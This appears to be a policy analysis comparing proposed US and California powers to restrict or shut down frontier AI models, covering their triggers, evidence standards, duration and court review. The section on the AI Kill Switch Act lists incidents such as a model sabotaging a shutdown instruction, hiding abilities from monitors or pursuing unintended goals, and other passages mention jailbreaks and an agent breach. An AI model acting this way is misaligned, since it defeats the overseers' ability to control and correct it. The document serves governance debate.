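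### Powers that do not need an emergency

Some of the proposals would create standing powers, which officials could use whenever a model met a legal test. Anthropic's framework, published with Amodei's June essay, would for example let the government block a model, or deter its release with fines tied to global revenue, if the model posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", whether or not the harm was imminent. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

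In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked for two measures that would not depend on an emergency: a power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

OpenAI's June blueprint is milder. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision analysis of the blueprint, explains that the government's testing body, CAISI, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

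An unsigned proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), contains no shutdown power. Federal agencies would have six months to write hazard levels for models, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require specific safeguards, much as the Energy Department categorizes nuclear hazards and health officials set biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to the models, and check that the safeguards matched each model's level.

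The comparison with laboratories also suggests that a dangerous model would create an emergency only if it escaped or its safeguards failed. A laboratory that stores a deadly virus is dangerous every day, but officials need emergency powers only if the virus escapes or the air filters fail.

### The emergency proposals

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its July text would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar power after certain incidents.

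Two announcements in November were much less specific. California's recommendations of November 18 called for authority to order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency", according to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also proposed standing powers, such as state safety standards for all AI companies and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act on them quickly in January, as reported in Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

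A day later the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline of their bill. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

The fifth proposal is a draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress. Politico obtained it in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). In the tables, "not stated" means that the information is missing from the announcement or, for Anthropic's draft, from the press coverage.

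| Proposal | Trigger | Evidence required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding with facts and reasons | Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A "covered incident" has occurred | Undefined | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director |
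| SAFE AI Act | "Serious and immediate danger", undefined | Not stated | Not stated in the announcement; the Commerce Secretary, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford |
| California's recommendations | "An emergency", undefined | Not stated | The state, with no office named |
| Anthropic's October draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Not stated | A judge, at Commerce's request |
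| Anthropic's June framework | "Significant risk of catastrophic harm", undefined | Not stated | The government, with no office named |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | No power to stop a model | Examiners' reviews | Federal agencies set the hazard levels |

The differences are just as large once officials have acted.

| Proposal | Duration | Company's right of reply | Court review | Remedies short of shutdown |
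|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Before the order unless time is too short, and at a hearing | After a final order | Limits on particular users, uses or means of access |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No limit | A petition within 48 hours of the order | On a petition within 60 days | Suspending accounts or ending user access |
| SAFE AI Act | Not stated | "Due process", undefined | Not stated | "Targeted" authority, undefined |
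| California's recommendations | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's October draft | Not stated | Not stated | A judge decides first | Not stated |
| Anthropic's June framework | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Fines |

The empty definitions matter because officials will have to apply them under pressure. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a November comparison on the trade blog Bureau of AI, says that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgment rather than measurement. Regulators can take a long time to settle the details. Khan points out that a 2022 law requires companies to report critical cyber incidents, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of one.

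### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act has the most careful procedure of the group. Before issuing a first, provisional order, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. The order would have to describe where the risk came from and what would end the restriction. The developer could apply for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the application. At the hearing, Commerce would have to show the developer its information and prove that "adequate evidence" supported the order, though the bill doesn't define "adequate".

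To continue, the Secretary would need to issue a full written finding and a final order. The order would lapse after 90 days unless a new finding justified renewal. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Orders could also be narrow. In June, such a power would have let Commerce restrict the public model but not the version for security partners, or allow the public model only if a particular filter was running.

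The definition of the trigger is weaker than the procedure. The bill copies California's thresholds for a catastrophic risk and defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending" one. Because "present" describes the risk rather than the harm, a model whose advice could help someone release a pathogen in two years arguably poses a present risk as soon as it is on sale. On that reading, almost any catastrophic risk from a released model is imminent, and the emergency power would be available at all times.

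Courts would have little chance to correct this early on, because they couldn't review a provisional order until a final order replaced it. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, and under this bill it could have ended before the hearing, let alone a lawsuit. A Secretary could let an order run for 45 days and then lapse without defending it in court. The bill makes an exception for constitutional claims against the law or the Secretary's authority. But the exception doesn't clearly cover a claim that a particular order punished a company for its speech, which is the kind of claim that Anthropic won before Judge Lin.

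The bill tries to stop officials from going around it. Its procedure would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But this clause applies only when that risk is the government's reason for acting. The June letter relied partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a later Secretary could give the same reason and argue that the clause didn't apply.

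According to the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the act would count the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody had been hurt. This is an improvement on California's law.

The sponsors have since updated the bill. Bureau of AI reports that the new version would add an Office of AI Security, a federal minimum for state AI laws, and civil penalties for near misses. The July text would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. If the penalties apply to near misses themselves rather than to failures to report them, they could give companies a reason to hide near misses.

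### A trigger that waits for an incident

The press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over any AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm". That would be a capability trigger. The text of the AI Kill Switch Act is quite different, because the Secretary must first determine that one of these things has happened outside structured testing:

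- the model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it did something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it concealed an ability, intention or action from a system meant to monitor it or shut it down;
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The first, third and fourth can apply before anyone is harmed. The fourth is so broad that, read literally, it would cover a shop's chatbot that gave unauthorized discounts to please customers. The main limit is that the Secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which ought to rule out shutting down a major model over a few discounts.

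The exception for testing could exclude more serious cases. Several of the attacks on real systems in 2026 began during security evaluations. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that an attack on an outside company no longer counted as a test. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, so a developer could argue that the exception still applied. Congress could fix this by specifying that the exception ends when a model reaches a system outside the test.

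The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* attributes the bill to science fiction about machines that bring down air traffic control. That objection was stronger before OpenAI's agent breached Australia's Medicare portal. The breach did little direct damage, but it might well meet the bill's definition of a loss of control, and officials could have responded with a much smaller measure than a shutdown.

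The bill is weakest on what happens after the Secretary issues an order. The order has no end date, and the Secretary doesn't have to say what would end it. If the company asks for reconsideration and the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can then go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the model stays off during the appeal unless the court intervenes.

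### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic told Politico that its October draft represented the proposals in its June framework, but according to the available accounts, the draft was narrower. The June framework covered any "significant" risk of catastrophe, while the draft required the risk to be imminent. In June the company listed four dangers, including AI that speeds up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny, the draft required the risk to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

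*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it arguably makes stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already is. Hashim has a point if the draft would prevent officials from using other laws. But the FRONTIER Act also contains such a limit, so this can't be the whole difference between them. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism.

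Under the draft, a Washington judge would have to approve a block, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). This requirement is worth keeping because it makes the power harder to use as a punishment. It needn't be slow, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The technology adviser Mark Neely, in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026), expects the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent" to matter more than the headline numbers. A law could combine the two designs by letting the Secretary act alone for, say, five days and requiring a judge's approval after that.

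### Testing two triggers on a model that has harmed nobody

Suppose a model like GPT-6.2 Astra breaks into a well-protected simulated network in every attempt, with its safeguards off, and has never harmed anyone.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary can do nothing about the break-ins, because they happened in a structured test and the model did what the testers told it to do. More successful tests wouldn't change this, since the bill requires an incident and a test doesn't count as one.

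The answer under the FRONTIER Act is less certain. The bill lists an attack without meaningful human oversight as one route to catastrophe, and the test showed that the model can carry one out. Commerce would still need evidence of scale and exposure, which the test didn't measure. Breaking into one research company would not obviously destroy $1 billion in property. The Secretary also has to find that the developer's own development, release or internal use of the model presents the risk, and customers get a version with the safeguards on. A cautious Secretary would probably decide that the test alone wasn't enough, though a bolder one could argue that the risk is already present because every safeguard fails eventually.

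Small changes to the case show where each trigger works badly.

| What happens | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes the test and its safeguards hold | Doubtful | No |
| A method for getting past the safeguards spreads online | Probably, if it unlocks the full ability | No, until it leads to an incident |
| Thieves copy the weights | Possibly, but an order wouldn't bind the thieves | No |
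| The model breaks into a real company during ordinary work and does little damage | Only if a far larger harm is foreseeable | Yes, if nobody intended the break-in |

The second row is the most worrying case under the AI Kill Switch Act. Officials would have to wait even though they would know that the model could do serious damage and that strangers could now make it do so. The first row is the problem case under the FRONTIER Act, because two reasonable officials could read the same words and reach opposite conclusions.

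A better trigger would follow the laboratory comparison. It could require officials to find that:

1. tests or incidents show that a named version of the model can cause harm on a stated scale;
2. the safeguards that kept people from using this ability have failed, or will be gone by a known date;
3. ordinary powers would take effect only after the last good chance to prevent the harm;
4. the order would substantially reduce the danger.

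The model that passes the test but keeps its safeguards fails the second condition, so officials would have to use ordinary powers. A working jailbreak for the same model could meet all four conditions. Stolen weights would meet the first two, but a shutdown would usually fail the fourth because the thieves would keep their copy, so officials would do better to warn the owners of vulnerable systems. A plan to publish the weights next week could meet all four even though the model hadn't harmed anyone.

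### Who should hold the power

A good trigger is of limited use if nobody competent can judge whether a model meets it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an AI security review agency with its own emergency remedies, protections against industry influence, and enough money to do its work. The agency would treat every developer alike, and allied countries could eventually recognize its reviews.

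Rasser expects the objection that industry would capture such an agency or that politicians would misuse it. He answers that both problems are worse without one. In June the administration acted on claims that Amazon had passed on, and no trusted public body could check them in a standard way. He calls an outcome decided by unvalidated corporate claims "the very definition of capture".

This is persuasive about June but less so about the long run. Capture usually happens slowly, as officials come to depend on the companies they regulate for staff, information and methods. Khan sees this danger in OpenAI's blueprint, which would have CAISI design its tests with the developers. She counts roughly five frontier labs, so the agency would keep hearing from the same few companies. She suggests that with so few labs, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently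 than private assessors.

Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator could still go easy on a company in the hope of being hired again. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would have the government do the evaluations at first, because no private market for them exists yet, and keep its authority to act even if one develops.

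David Sacks criticized the June essay, and later Amodei's November plan, as "regulatory capture", by which he means a company proposing rules that suit itself. The objection is strongest against standing duties, such as mandatory evaluations. The July text of the FRONTIER Act partly addresses it by requiring assessments by licensed outside verifiers only from developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The objection is weaker against an emergency power, which costs a company little until somebody uses it. Investors may still charge for the risk, though, and a vague trigger increases that risk.

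Political abuse is the harder problem. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026), warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected speech. Moving the power from Commerce to a new agency wouldn't prevent abuse if the president could fire the agency's head for refusing to punish a critic. Written findings, automatic expiry and early review by a judge would do more, because they work even when the official acts in bad faith. An agency would still help the judge by producing test results that a company and its competitors could compare.

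### Whether the ability is already available

Michelle Lopes Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, adds a condition that no version of the five triggers clearly contains. Before restricting an American model that runs on its developer's computers, the government should have to show that the ability isn't already available in open-weight or foreign systems. If it is, she argues, the restriction doesn't improve security and pushes users toward models that no American official can switch off.

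The July text of the FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach. Like California's law, it would not let a developer defend itself by citing a competitor's chatbot. That suits a reporting duty, but Maldonado's question is the right one for a shutdown, because an order doesn't reduce the danger if attackers still have an equally good tool.

Her condition needs some limits to be workable. Nobody can prove that no model anywhere has a certain ability, so officials could test a published list of leading open and foreign models. They should also compare cost and reliability. If one model breaks into a network for $168 and another succeeds once in fifty tries at $1,000 each, the same break-in costs about $50,000 with the second model, and calling the ability "available" would be misleading. In a real emergency, the comparison might have to come a few days after a provisional order, when it would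 help officials decide whether to continue the order.

The condition also limits how long a restriction can be useful. If open models will match a capability in eight months, keeping the model off the market for a year achieves little in the last four months. Officials could account for this when renewing a restriction under the FRONTIER Act, because each renewal requires a finding based on current facts.

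Maldonado would make shutdown the last of several steps. Officials would first describe the jailbreak to the company in confidence and give it a fixed time to repair the safeguards. If that failed, they could restrict the particular behavior or limit the strongest models to vetted users. She also wants a common severity scale for jailbreaks, like the system security researchers use to catalog software flaws. These steps work well for a fault like the one in June but poorly for an attack in progress, and she makes an exception for a credible risk of catastrophic harm.

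### Models that nobody can recall

No shutdown power can stop strangers from using model weights they have already downloaded. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them, but not a student who had copied the model a month earlier or a criminal in another country.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. It would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their models, but no developer can shut down copies made from published weights. A strict reading could amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the largest models, while a reading limited to the company's own service would leave those copies uncovered. Officials would have to consider how developers make weights available when defining which models the bill covers, but the bill doesn't specify which reading applies.

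Maldonado concludes that the government should evaluate open-weight models before publication, when it can still change the outcome. This requires a standing duty to notify officials and allow time for tests, because an emergency power is useless if officials learn of a model only after its release. The delay could be short and end automatically if the tests found nothing serious. For models already published abroad, she suggests sanctions or remedies under international law, but neither would remove copies that attackers had already downloaded. The remaining defenses are those that don't depend on controlling the model, such as repairing vulnerable software and screening orders for synthetic DNA.
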